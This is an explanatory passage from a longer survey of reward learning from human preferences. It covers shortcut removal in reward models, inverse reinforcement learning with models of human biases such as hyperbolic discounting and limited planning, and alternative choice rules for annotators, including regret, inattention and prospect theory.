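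They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The formula implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%, so more data is unlikely to solve the problem.

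The theory treats the qualities of different answers as independent, so a comparison between two answers gives no information about a third. This leaves no room for good assumptions to help, because designers add structure so that evidence about some answers carries over to others. The proxies in the experiment were general-purpose networks, so the result doesn't rule out faster progress with a well-chosen structure. The experiment also leaves out the errors of real annotators. The gold model's scores define quality, so if it scored long answers higher, length would count as part of quality.

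### Removing a named shortcut

The method that Li and colleagues propose, called DIR, tries to keep a reward model from using a particular shortcut. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If a model's choices were unrelated to which answer was longer, the mutual information between them would be zero. If the longer answer won every time, and was listed first in half the pairs, it would be one bit. Training aims to maximise

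information between the model's choice and the two answers − λ × information between its choice and the shortcut

where λ (lambda) determines how much the second part matters. The first part leads back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, a small classifier looks at the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers and guesses which is longer. The reward model learns to make that guess uninformative, while the classifier keeps learning to guess better. Unlike earlier corrections based on linear correlation, this can also remove curved or otherwise complicated relationships.

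DIR worked well against planted shortcuts. The preferences for bold text and lists fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, and accuracy in the hardest flattery test rose from 79.7% to 86.2%. The effect on length was smaller. The correlation fell from 0.533 to 0.468. A language model trained against the length-corrected reward gave answers averaging 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the original model. Its average over nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2, though about three-quarters of that gain came from a single trivia test. A much cruder correction, which subtracted a fixed amount for every token, lowered the average to 61.4.

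Removing a shortcut imposes its own assumption on the reward, because someone has to name the shortcut in advance and decide how much of its influence to remove. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard items from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy items, where simple cues often point to the right answer. Length can also be a sign of useful detail, and the comparisons alone can't determine how much of its influence to remove. Li and colleagues chose a λ of 1 because it gave the best balance on their benchmarks, so their choice depended partly on how those benchmarks measure quality.

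Correcting for named shortcuts leaves any others available to the model. In the 2024 study of direct preference optimisation, correcting for length didn't cure overoptimisation and may have made it worse, as one would expect if the model had started exploiting other flaws. InfoRM, a rival method, compresses everything the reward model represents rather than targeting named shortcuts, but it scored 84.0% in the hardest flattery test, slightly less than DIR.

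Advocates of learning from data can fairly reply that one named property and one number are a small addition to a network with billions of learned parameters. They could also fairly reply that the network should learn the annotators' habits from data too.

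## The case for modelling how people plan

A system that learns annotators' habits along with their preferences will optimise for both. Some researchers want to separate the two by describing the habits before learning starts. They argue that people's mistakes follow patterns, such as giving in to immediate temptations, planning only a few steps ahead and overlooking things they aren't used to watching for. A system with a model of these patterns can infer what someone wanted even from behaviour that failed to get it.

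A planner describes behaviour that takes several steps. It is a procedure that turns a reward function into actions, biases included. The system runs the planner on each candidate reward function and favours the candidates that would have produced what the person did. Most inverse reinforcement learning uses a "noisily rational" planner, which looks all the way ahead and errs only at random, with beta setting how often. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah, who had worked on the problem as a graduate student at Berkeley, explained how this goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake every time. Random errors are unlikely to repeat so consistently, so the system infers that the person wanted the bad option.

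### A preference that reverses

Shah's example of a regular mistake involves chocolate. Someone might prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one chocolate in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, they take the one chocolate rather than wait until tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting is a formula for this pattern. A reward R that is d steps away has a present value of

R / (1 + k × d)

where k measures how steeply the person discounts delay. Suppose k is 1 and someone is walking towards a reward of 5, with a reward of 9 available three steps after it.

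| Steps to the smaller reward | Present value of the 5 | Present value of the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.25 |

From five steps away, she prefers the 9. Her preference reverses between three steps away and two, and she takes the 5 when she reaches it.

An observer who assumes that she plans consistently and doesn't discount delay will conclude that the smaller reward is worth more to her, when it is worth 4 less. Seeing her make the same choice again makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. If it is deciding whether the smaller reward is better by 1 or worse by 1, with a beta of 1, ten such choices favour the wrong answer by about 22,000 to 1.

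The observer could allow for exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with every step of delay. It would conclude that she is very impatient, with rewards losing at least 18% of their value per step. But exponential discounting never reverses a preference as the rewards get closer, so the observer would wrongly predict that, five steps away, she would turn down an offer to be taken past the smaller reward to the larger one.

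### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds hyperbolic discounting into a system that infers preferences. The test world is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. An agent called Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Her route makes sense if she set out for the cafe and gave in to temptation. It makes little sense if she wanted donuts from the start, since the other branch was closer, or if she wanted the cafe all along. A second agent, Beth, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop.

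Economists would call Alice naive, because she plans as if she will weigh the options later just as she does now, and Beth sophisticated, because she correctly predicts that she will give in. In the earlier example, a naive planner five steps from the smaller reward expects to get the 9, so she takes the direct path and ends up with the 5. A sophisticated planner knows that the direct path will get her only the 5, which is worth 0.83 to her now. If a detour one step longer avoids the temptation, the 9 at the end of it is worth 0.90 to her now, so she takes the detour. An observer without a theory of temptation could explain the detour only as chance or a preference for the longer route.

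The system doesn't know in advance whether an agent is naive, sophisticated or consistent. It considers combinations of the agent's type, the value of each restaurant, the agent's beliefs about which restaurants are open, k and the amount of random error. For each combination it calculates how probable the observed route would be, then applies Bayes' rule. The unknowns constrain one another. If Alice is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

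Evans and colleagues also gave the system three trips by one agent, who ate at the donut chain twice and the cafe once. The system put the probability that the agent preferred the cafe at 0.59. A version that assumed the agent was time-consistent inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe trip as random error. When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The reported margin was 7 points, so opinion could have been evenly split. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count choices than that they agree with the system.

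In another experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, who had not seen the earlier episodes, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking one donut branch better than the other, more often than temptation, and the system also ranked those explanations higher.

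Evans and colleagues invented the routes, so the experiments compare the system's guesses with people's guesses, not with anyone's actual preferences. If people consistently misjudge one another's preferences, a system that agrees with them will make the same mistakes. The researchers wanted future work to find a different standard of comparison.

Their system also treats the undiscounted value of a restaurant as what the agent really wants. Filan questioned this kind of reasoning when Shah used eating cake as an example of short-term bias. He argued that people can care about their health and still think a slice of cake is worth it, and that they show they care about staying alive when they put on a seat belt. Shah replied that a system that assumes perfect planning would fit both facts by inferring that people dislike violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.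 He is right that a complicated enough reward can make any mistake look optimal. But Filan's objection is also valid, because someone has to decide whether a choice made in advance or one made on the spot better reflects what a person wants, and the hyperbolic formula doesn't determine this.

### Biases as a way to save effort

Psychologists have catalogued many biases besides temptation. Ho and Griffiths point out that each finding describes what people do in a particular kind of situation, and that it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new situation. A designer who models biases one at a time would therefore have to guess which ones apply wherever the system is used.

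Resource rationality is an attempt to derive the biases from a single principle. The classical theory of rational choice defines which action is best but leaves out the effort of finding it. In resource rationality, the best way of deciding is the one that best balances that effort against the quality of the choice. A quick strategy that is sometimes wrong can be better than an accurate one that takes too long, and psychologists observe its regular errors as biases.

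Suppose someone can take an option that she knows is worth 5, or first look into another that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Looking raises her expected reward from 5 to 6.5, because half the time she finds the 8 and otherwise she takes the 5. If the time and effort of looking are as bad for her as losing 2 of reward, she takes the 5 without looking and half the time misses the 8. An observer who assumes she knew both values would conclude, in those cases, that she preferred the worse option. If all the rewards were ten times larger, looking would gain her 15 for the same time and effort, and she would look. An observer who includes a single number for the time and effort of looking can predict both the mistake at low stakes and its disappearance at high stakes.

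This is why Ho and Griffiths expect such models to carry over to new settings. A designer specifies what the person wants and how much time and effort thinking takes, then calculates how the person would decide. The calculation treats thinking as a series of mental actions, each taking some time or effort, that ends with the decision to stop and act, so engineers can use the same mathematics as for a robot's physical actions. In one study that tracked people's eyes as they chose between three snacks, people looked longer at the snacks they valued more. In the theory, each moment of looking gives one more noisy estimate of a snack's value, and people look longer at the snacks they might choose because good estimates matter most for those.

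Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, doubt that this will work. They consider a version that explains biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They think it would be extremely difficult to put into practice. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they say is certainly false. A craving for sugar may once have been a reliable guide to survival that took little computation, but someone eating sweets today doesn't necessarily want whatever the craving evolved to achieve.

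The version that Ho and Griffiths describe largely avoids the objection about evolution, because the designer calculates the best strategy for the person's own goals and present limits. The practical difficulty remains. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, including Ho, 2025) tries to address it by modelling drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. Keeping an object in mind takes 1 point of effort, and the driver tends to choose the set of objects that best balances good driving against effort. The model also includes a bias for each kind of object, because experience affects what drivers attend to. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it.

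In the simplest test world, a simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. A car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. With a bias of −10 against noticing ice, the driver will usually notice a patch only if ignoring it would lose more than 11 points on average. At that setting, the driver crossed one patch and avoided another. With a bias of −100, the driver crossed both and risked hitting the parked cars.

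Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 drives. They could estimate a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars, because hitting a parked car has such serious consequences that most drivers notice it whatever their bias. Where a person drives therefore limits what an observer can learn about them. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses this limit by choosing environments that reveal more about how a person plans.

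The method also worked in road scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, so such models can handle more than toy grids. But the drivers in those scenes were simulated too, and the researchers already knew the reward and inferred only the biases. A system that learns what people want would have to infer both. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection also partly applies to the added bias terms, since the designer has to estimate them from behaviour and can't derive them from the cost of attention.

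### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

People also fail because they start acting before they have a complete plan. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) place an agent in a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one case the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can never reach the gem. A planner that always looks all the way ahead would rarely make this mistake, but a person watching can easily tell which gem the agent wanted.

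In the planner that Tan and colleagues use, the agent searches for a route until it uses up a limited budget, then follows the most promising partial route it found. When it reaches the end of that route or something unexpected happens, it searches again. The budget varies at random and averages 38 maze states with the settings in their main tests. The observing system keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it extends the guesses that have run out of plan, gives more weight to those that predicted the move, and discards those that have become improbable.

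Eight people watched ten such paths and said which gem they thought the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the system's, and at 0.51 with those of a system that assumed a noisily rational planner. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. Under noisy rationality, undoing a step is a fairly likely random error, so the second system kept rating the old goal as likely after people had changed their minds.

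Tan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. After about three-quarters of the path, the results were:

| Task | Possible goals | Limited-budget planner | Noisily rational planner | Noisily rational planner, given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
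| Detecting computer intrusions | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The limited-budget planner did far better than the ordinary noisily rational one in the last three tasks, but much of the benefit came from needing less computation. The noisily rational planner has to work out good behaviour from every state it might meet, and in those tasks it often ran out of computation before it finished. When the researchers specified which states it should concentrate on, it beat the limited-budget planner in all four tasks at this stage, although it was less accurate a quarter of the way through in three of them. Needing less computation is still useful, since the path isn't available to a real system in advance.

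The researchers had generated the imperfect paths in these tests with their own planner, which gave their method an advantage. In a separate test on paths from five people, the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task, so it doesn't depend on people planning exactly as its planner does. It needs a list of possible goals that includes the right one. For robots that learn from demonstrations, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes this restriction by writing each candidate goal as a short computer program.

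### How much detail the planner needs

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested limited foresight on larger sets of human data. In one game, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a highway. Earlier experiments had suggested that people look less far ahead under time pressure and stop considering a line of action once it leads to a large loss. Kim and colleagues therefore let foresight vary from moment to moment. For the road crossing, they trained four planners that add up the same reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and roughly estimate the reward after that. A separate network sets each planner's weight according to the situation.

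On episodes held out from training, this model's top prediction matched the person's action 64.7% of the time in the crossing game, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that plans without a limit. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The model's measures of a person's foresight also correlated with questionnaire measures of anxiety and impulsiveness. But the reward it learned was consistent with the standard method's, so the better account of planning improved predictions of what people would do much more than it changed the conclusion about what they wanted.

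Other errors disappear with practice, and modelling how people learn can reveal more about their preferences than modelling a fixed level of skill. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example that amounts to two buttons, each of which produces an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A beginner who presses one button, gets a banana and switches to the other probably prefers apples.

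In a grid world with 25 candidate rewards, a system that wrongly assumed the learner's behaviour was fixed gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. A system that modelled learning did much better in most cases, even when it misjudged how much the learner relied on the rewards that actually followed an action rather than on its own estimates of later rewards. For a learner that relied on a mix midway between these, the system gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings tested. These results suggest that a planner can be wrong in its details as long as it includes the right kind of error, though all the learners were simulated.

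A designer who doesn't know which kind of error to include could try to learn the planner as well. Shah and his co-authors tried this with a neural network, using simulated people who were overconfident, short-sighted or prone to hyperbolic discounting. The researchers still had to assume either that people plan almost perfectly or that the designer already knows what people want in half of the tasks. Even then, learning the biases worked only slightly better than assuming noisy rationality. The neural planner also introduced errors that an exact calculation would have avoided.

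By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed that noisy rationality is a reasonable default. It gives every action some probability and gives better actions more, and he thought those were the properties that mattered. He still expected it to need more data than a planner with the right biases, and to settle on the wrong reward where people make systematic mistakes. But he no longer thought that an AI system should get its objective mainly by watching people. He imagined an assistant that reads, surveys the people affected and checks its plans with the user. Inference from behaviour would make up much less than a fifth of what it does.

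## The case for modelling how people compare options

A planner describes what people do over several steps, but most reward models for language models learn from single choices between two answers. The human model is then just a choice rule, usually Bradley-Terry. That rule is simplest in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two choices:

log odds of choosing A over B = β × (r(A) − r(B))

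Suppose three out of four annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The log odds are log 3, or about 1.1, so with a beta of 1 the reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 higher. Asking more annotators of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise. Anything that influences people's choices ends up in the reward unless the choice rule accounts for it separately. Researchers have therefore proposed rules with different assumptions about what people compare, how much they notice, how they weigh gains and losses, or how reliable each choice is.

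### Good decisions or good outcomes

When people compare clips of behaviour, the standard rule assumes that they add up the reward collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return. They argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were, which they measure by regret. In a task without chance events,

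regret = V(start) − (reward collected in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given position. Regret is zero if every decision in the clip was the best available, and positive otherwise. The choice rule is then Bradley-Terry with regret in place of reward, so that lower regret is better:

log odds of preferring clip A to clip B = regret(B) − regret(A)

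One of their examples has two cars near a brick wall. The first drives towards the wall at high speed, and the clip ends just before the crash. The second starts in danger of crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash loses 100 points, a scrape loses 1, and by the end of its clip the first car can no longer stop in time.

| Clip | V(start) | Reward in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
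| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return rule compares 0 with −1, so it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the car that is about to crash. The regret rule predicts that almost everyone will prefer the other car.

When outcomes depend on chance, the general version of regret uses each action's average result instead of what actually followed. Buying a winning lottery ticket then counts as just as bad a decision as buying a losing one, whereas the partial-return rule ranks the winning ticket higher. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are asked.

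To test the two rules, the researchers taught 50 people to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each step, depending on the road surface. Because the researchers had set these rewards, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip and check which better predicted people's 1,812 preferences. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Regret is the better rule, but it is far from a full account of how these people chose.

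The choice of rule mattered most when data were scarce. The researchers divided the preferences into smaller sets and learned a reward from each. With up to about 90 preferences per set, the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return rule. With about 180 or more, both rules always did. However, some of the preferences came from a second round of data collection, done only to help the partial-return rule. Without that round, that rule produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

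The partial-return rule has another weakness that more data of the same kind can't fix. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step turns the −1 into +1. Clips of the same length all gain the same amount, so the rule predicts the same choices between them as before. Adding a constant to every score is harmless for single answers from a language model, but here it changes the best behaviour, because an agent that earns 1 per step does best by never reaching the goal. The regret rule predicts different choices for the two rewards, because a step towards the goal is a good decision under the first and a bad one under the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret rule would be enough to recover the best behaviour.

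### What people expect of the agent

The regret rule assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in a field they don't know well. It also assumes that they judge each decision as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace this perfect agent with the one the annotator has in mind:

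log odds of preferring A to B = β × (advantage of A's actions − advantage of B's actions)

The advantage of an action is how much better or worse the agent would do by taking it than by behaving as usual, given what the annotator believes about its ability. If the annotator believes the agent is perfect, the formula becomes the regret rule.

Their example is a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer one inland. Suppose the cliff route saves time worth 10 points and going over the edge loses 100. An annotator who thinks the car has a 2% chance of falling expects the cliff route to gain 10 points and lose 2, so she prefers it. An annotator who thinks the chance is 20% expects it to gain 10 and lose 20, so she prefers the inland route. Two annotators who want the same thing can therefore give opposite answers.

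If the annotator overrates the car, her answers may train it to take a route it can't drive safely. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. They define the ideal belief as one whose comparisons would produce the best trained agent. If an annotator's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ in one situation, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 20. The proof covers only error-free comparisons of single steps.

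In a human study, priming people to expect more or less of the agent significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, training on comparisons from annotators who assumed a perfect agent often produced a worse agent. Both results suggest that a designer should know what annotators believe about the agent. But if the designer also has to infer those beliefs from the comparisons, the same data must determine both the beliefs and the reward.

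### Changing the people instead of the rule

A designer can also keep a simple choice rule and help annotators follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery van. They taught everyone the same rewards, then steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret. The results for how well people's choices fitted each rule, compared with a group that got no steering, were:

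| Method | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, followed by a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

The first method is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could show annotators the right numbers would already know the reward. Rewording the question takes the least effort. To encourage people to use regret, the researchers asked which path reflected better decision-making, and to encourage partial return, they asked which had better immediate outcomes.

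The researchers think regret training failed to carry over to the new task because calculating regret tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, since people with no training already followed the regret rule on the new task more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return rule. This comparison supports Knox and colleagues' account.

A closer fit to the rule did not always produce a better reward. People trained in the partial-return rule followed it well, but the reward learned from their answers led to worse driving than the reward learned from the untrained group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the partial-return rule does not determine a unique reward, which would be a problem even if annotators followed the rule perfectly.

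So far these results matter more for robots and games than for chatbots. Most training of language models compares single answers, and the rules make much the same predictions for those comparisons. The researchers expect the choice of rule to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions.

### Close calls and hidden differences

With single answers, a more pressing problem is that annotators may not notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives every pair of answers its own beta and adds a second term:

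log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

Here R is the reward the annotator would assign after careful thought, and β measures how much attention they give this comparison. The default, η (eta), covers influences unrelated to R, such as which answer comes first on the screen. The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In that theory, β is 1 divided by the effort needed per unit of information, so doubling the effort of checking an answer halves the attention the annotator gives it.

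Suppose two summaries are almost equally good, with a reward difference of 0.1, and annotators read both carefully, with a beta of 1. In another pair, one summary contains an invented statistic, so the reward difference is 5, but almost nobody checks, so beta is only 0.02. In both cases the log odds of choosing the better summary (beta times the reward difference) are 0.1, and 52.5% of annotators choose it. Bradley-Terry therefore treats both pairs as near-ties. This is right for the first pair, but in the second it trains the reward model to barely penalise an invented statistic.

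Uneven attention can even put answers in the wrong order when most annotators get every comparison right. In Xing's example, the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A is better than the others because its sources are accurate, which takes time to check, while C is worse than B because of obvious spelling mistakes. With one choice of scale, the numbers are:

| Pair | True difference | Attention (β) | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer |
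|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

Bradley-Terry can't fit all three rows. If A is 0.1 ahead of B and B is 0.5 ahead of C, then A should be 0.6 ahead of C, but in the data it is only 0.1 ahead. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best compromise gives C a score of 0, A about 0.27 and B about 0.33. B scores highest because it beat C by much more than A did. If attention were the same for every pair, the scores would be in the right order.

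Low attention also makes each answer less informative. For small differences, the number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows with 1 / β². If the options differ by 1 and the designer accepts a 5% risk of getting the order wrong, Xing's lower bound is 4 answers at β = 1 and 325 at β = 0.1. Giving annotators more time or help on hard comparisons may therefore be worth more than collecting more hurried answers.

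Xing looked for signs of this problem in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. The part of the data that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% from noise alone. Noise would produce a value this high less than 1% of the time.

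This is good evidence that no single score per model fits the votes perfectly, but the misfit is only about 0.003 bits of information per vote before allowing for noise. Xing concedes that inattention may not be the cause. The votes pool many people and many kinds of question, and a model better at poetry and worse at code could produce the same pattern.

The formula also shows why choices alone can't identify the reward. They reveal only the total log odds, so a designer can explain the same data with almost any reward by adjusting attention and defaults. Measuring how people decide, including how long they take, might help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference in closeness was known for each pair. Response times carried information about the size of that difference, but the choices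 carried almost none. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The relationship between difference and choice was also six times steeper for some people than for others.

Annotation companies could record response times cheaply. But a slow answer in this experiment meant that the bars were nearly tied, and nothing in the experiment resembled the invented statistic, which is a large difference that people overlook. An annotator who doesn't think to check the statistic might answer quickly, so response times could make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. Xing's proposal needs a test on text with planted errors.

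### Building the distortion in

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. It has two parts. The value function says how good or bad an outcome feels compared with a reference point, such as what the person has now. For an outcome that differs from the reference point by x, the value is

x^α for a gain, and −λ × |x|^α for a loss

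An α (alpha) below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A λ (lambda) above 1 means that losses hurt more than equal gains please, which is called loss aversion. For example, a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 pays $60 on average. With an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, winning has a subjective value of 57.5 and losing has one of −129.5. The gamble's average subjective value is then 20.1, about the same as that of a guaranteed $30, so someone with these settings would rather take $31 than play.

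The weighting function describes how people distort probabilities. They tend to give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to moderate ones. If a is the true probability of doing at least as well as some outcome, the perceived probability is

a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

For most people γ is between 0 and 1, and at 1 there is no distortion. This γ is not the discount factor. Suppose a gamble now offers a 20% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of $50. With a γ of 0.61, the 20% chance of $100 feels like 26%, and the 80% chance of winning at least $50 feels like 61%. The 60% chance of winning exactly $50 therefore feels like the difference, 35%.

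*KTO* (2024), by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, brought the value function into the training of language models. The method learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. The outcome being valued is the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since training began. If a good answer is now three times likelier, the outcome is 1.1. Training pushes good answers above a reference point and bad ones below it. The value function flattens far from that point, so making an already likely answer even likelier gains little. Ethayarajh's group left out the weighting function because people never see the full range of answers a model might give.

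*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) also uses the weighting function, to help explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In online training, a language model keeps writing new answers and learning from their scores. In offline training, it learns from a fixed collection of answers, which is cheaper. Other researchers have attributed the gap to the wider coverage of fresh data, among other things. Liu and colleagues argue that training should use answers in proportion to how often people imagine the model would produce them. A model's own fresh answers are closer to those proportions than a collection written by a much weaker or stronger model.

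They find a second resemblance in clipping, a feature of the common reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO. Clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word), and its inventors introduced it to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues derive a way of skipping tokens that imitates the weighting function and prove that clipping is a special case of this method, so on their view developers had been copying a human bias without knowing it.

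If that is right, offline training should improve once it copies the bias too. The researchers updated the reference model every few steps to keep it close to the model in training, and they clipped each token's change in probability, with different limits for rises and falls. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, the share of answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's rose from just over 15% to roughly 25%, about the same as with online training. In some cases training was more than six times faster. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the modified method and standard online training both scored about 59%, but the modified method collected new answers 64 times less often.

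These results are useful for training models, but they are weaker evidence for the psychology. Measuring how people perceive the probabilities of a model's answers is impractical, so the researchers assumed that the distortion has the same shape as it does for money. Fresher reference models and different clipping limits could also help for technical reasons. The mathematics result suggests this, since a program decides whether an answer is right and human perception plays no part. Liu and colleagues present prospect theory as one possible explanation. They also say that the method can close the gap only if the offline answers are reasonably likely under the starting model. A more direct test would vary the shape of the distortion and check whether the human one works best.

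### Taking the distortion out

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to keep people's biases out of the reward model. Their running example is a famous question about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

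The method keeps Bradley-Terry but gives every comparison its own beta. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ (theta) is the threshold at which distrust begins and k determines how sharply beta falls around it. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a beta of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge looks at the answer the annotator chose and not just at the question, so someone who gets the Linda question right still counts almost fully.

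No fixed beta could rank the correct answer above a biased one that most annotators chose. If three annotators choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, Bradley-Terry puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1 / β, so lowering beta for everyone only widens the gap. If the three biased choices get a beta of 0.02 and the correct one gets 0.98, the correct answer comes out 3.6 ahead. Xing's argument that choices can't reveal attention doesn't apply here, because the information about reliability comes from outside the choices.

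Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 different biases. No people labelled them. The researchers paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased, then generated the labels themselves in fixed proportions. Before this training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Afterwards the results were:

| Labels for the correct and the biased answer | Fixed beta of 1 | Variable beta |
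|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When labels favoured the biased answer 3 to 1, other fixed betas and random betas did about as badly as a beta of 1. The variable beta improved results without significantly changing the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

The improvement depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the variable beta raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed one. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to misidentify which answer was biased, and they chose k and θ on questions with known answers. Real annotators would have biases that nobody had listed,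 and many of their comparisons would have no correct answer to check against.

If the judge is good enough, the human labels may be unnecessary. On these questions, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, while the simulated annotators chose the correct one only 25% of the time. Horter and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random betas, but a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would be a stronger baseline. To justify their use, the human labels would have to add information to those verdicts, as they probably would on questions of taste or of what a particular user needs.

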